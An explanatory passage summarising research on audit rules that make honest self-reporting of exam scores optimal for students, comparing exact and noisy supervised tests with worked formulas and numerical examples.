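### Audits that are themselves noisy

Audits can also deter agents who know the rules, even if most are never audited. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers a home exam in which students report their own scores and can lie freely. The teacher can give some of them a supervised test, and wants honesty to be every student's best choice.

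If the supervised test reveals a student's true score exactly, the teacher can offer everyone a minimum grade $\gamma$ without any check. A student who reports a higher score $r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, faces an audit with probability

$$\frac{r-\gamma}{r+\xi},$$

where $\xi$ is how far below zero the teacher may push a cheat's grade. With a minimum grade of 0.6 and no negative grades, a student who claims 0.9 has a one-in-three chance of an audit. A liar keeps the 0.9 two-thirds of the time and otherwise gets zero, for an average of 0.6, the same as the minimum grade. If the teacher can push a cheat's grade down to −1, an audit probability of about 16% is enough.

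Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule with the same limit on penalties achieves both fewer audits and less grade inflation, provided that honest students never lose marks. Using the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, they calculate that auditing 20% of students would keep average inflation below 5% of the grade, even without negative grades.

This rule breaks down when the supervised test is noisy. An honest student may have a bad day and score below the reported figure, which would look like cheating. One of Meir and colleagues' alternatives audits each student with a probability equal to the reported score. Students who escape the audit get their reported score plus 0.25, and those who face it get twice their test score minus 0.75. If a student's true average is $t$, the expected grade is

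$$\tfrac14 + 2rt - r^2,$$

which is highest when the student reports $r=t$. A student with a true average of 0.6 expects 0.61 by being honest and 0.52 by claiming 0.9. The noise in the supervised test doesn't affect this, because only its average matters.

But the noisy version needs far more auditing. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the teacher has to audit half the class, grades are about 0.08 too high on average, and an unlucky student can end up with −0.75. Meir and colleagues' formulas imply that with an exact test, the teacher could keep the same inflation and maximum penalty while auditing only about 11% of students. They conjecture that if the test is noisy and grades can't go below zero, the teacher can do no better than to audit a random share of the class and give everyone else full marks.
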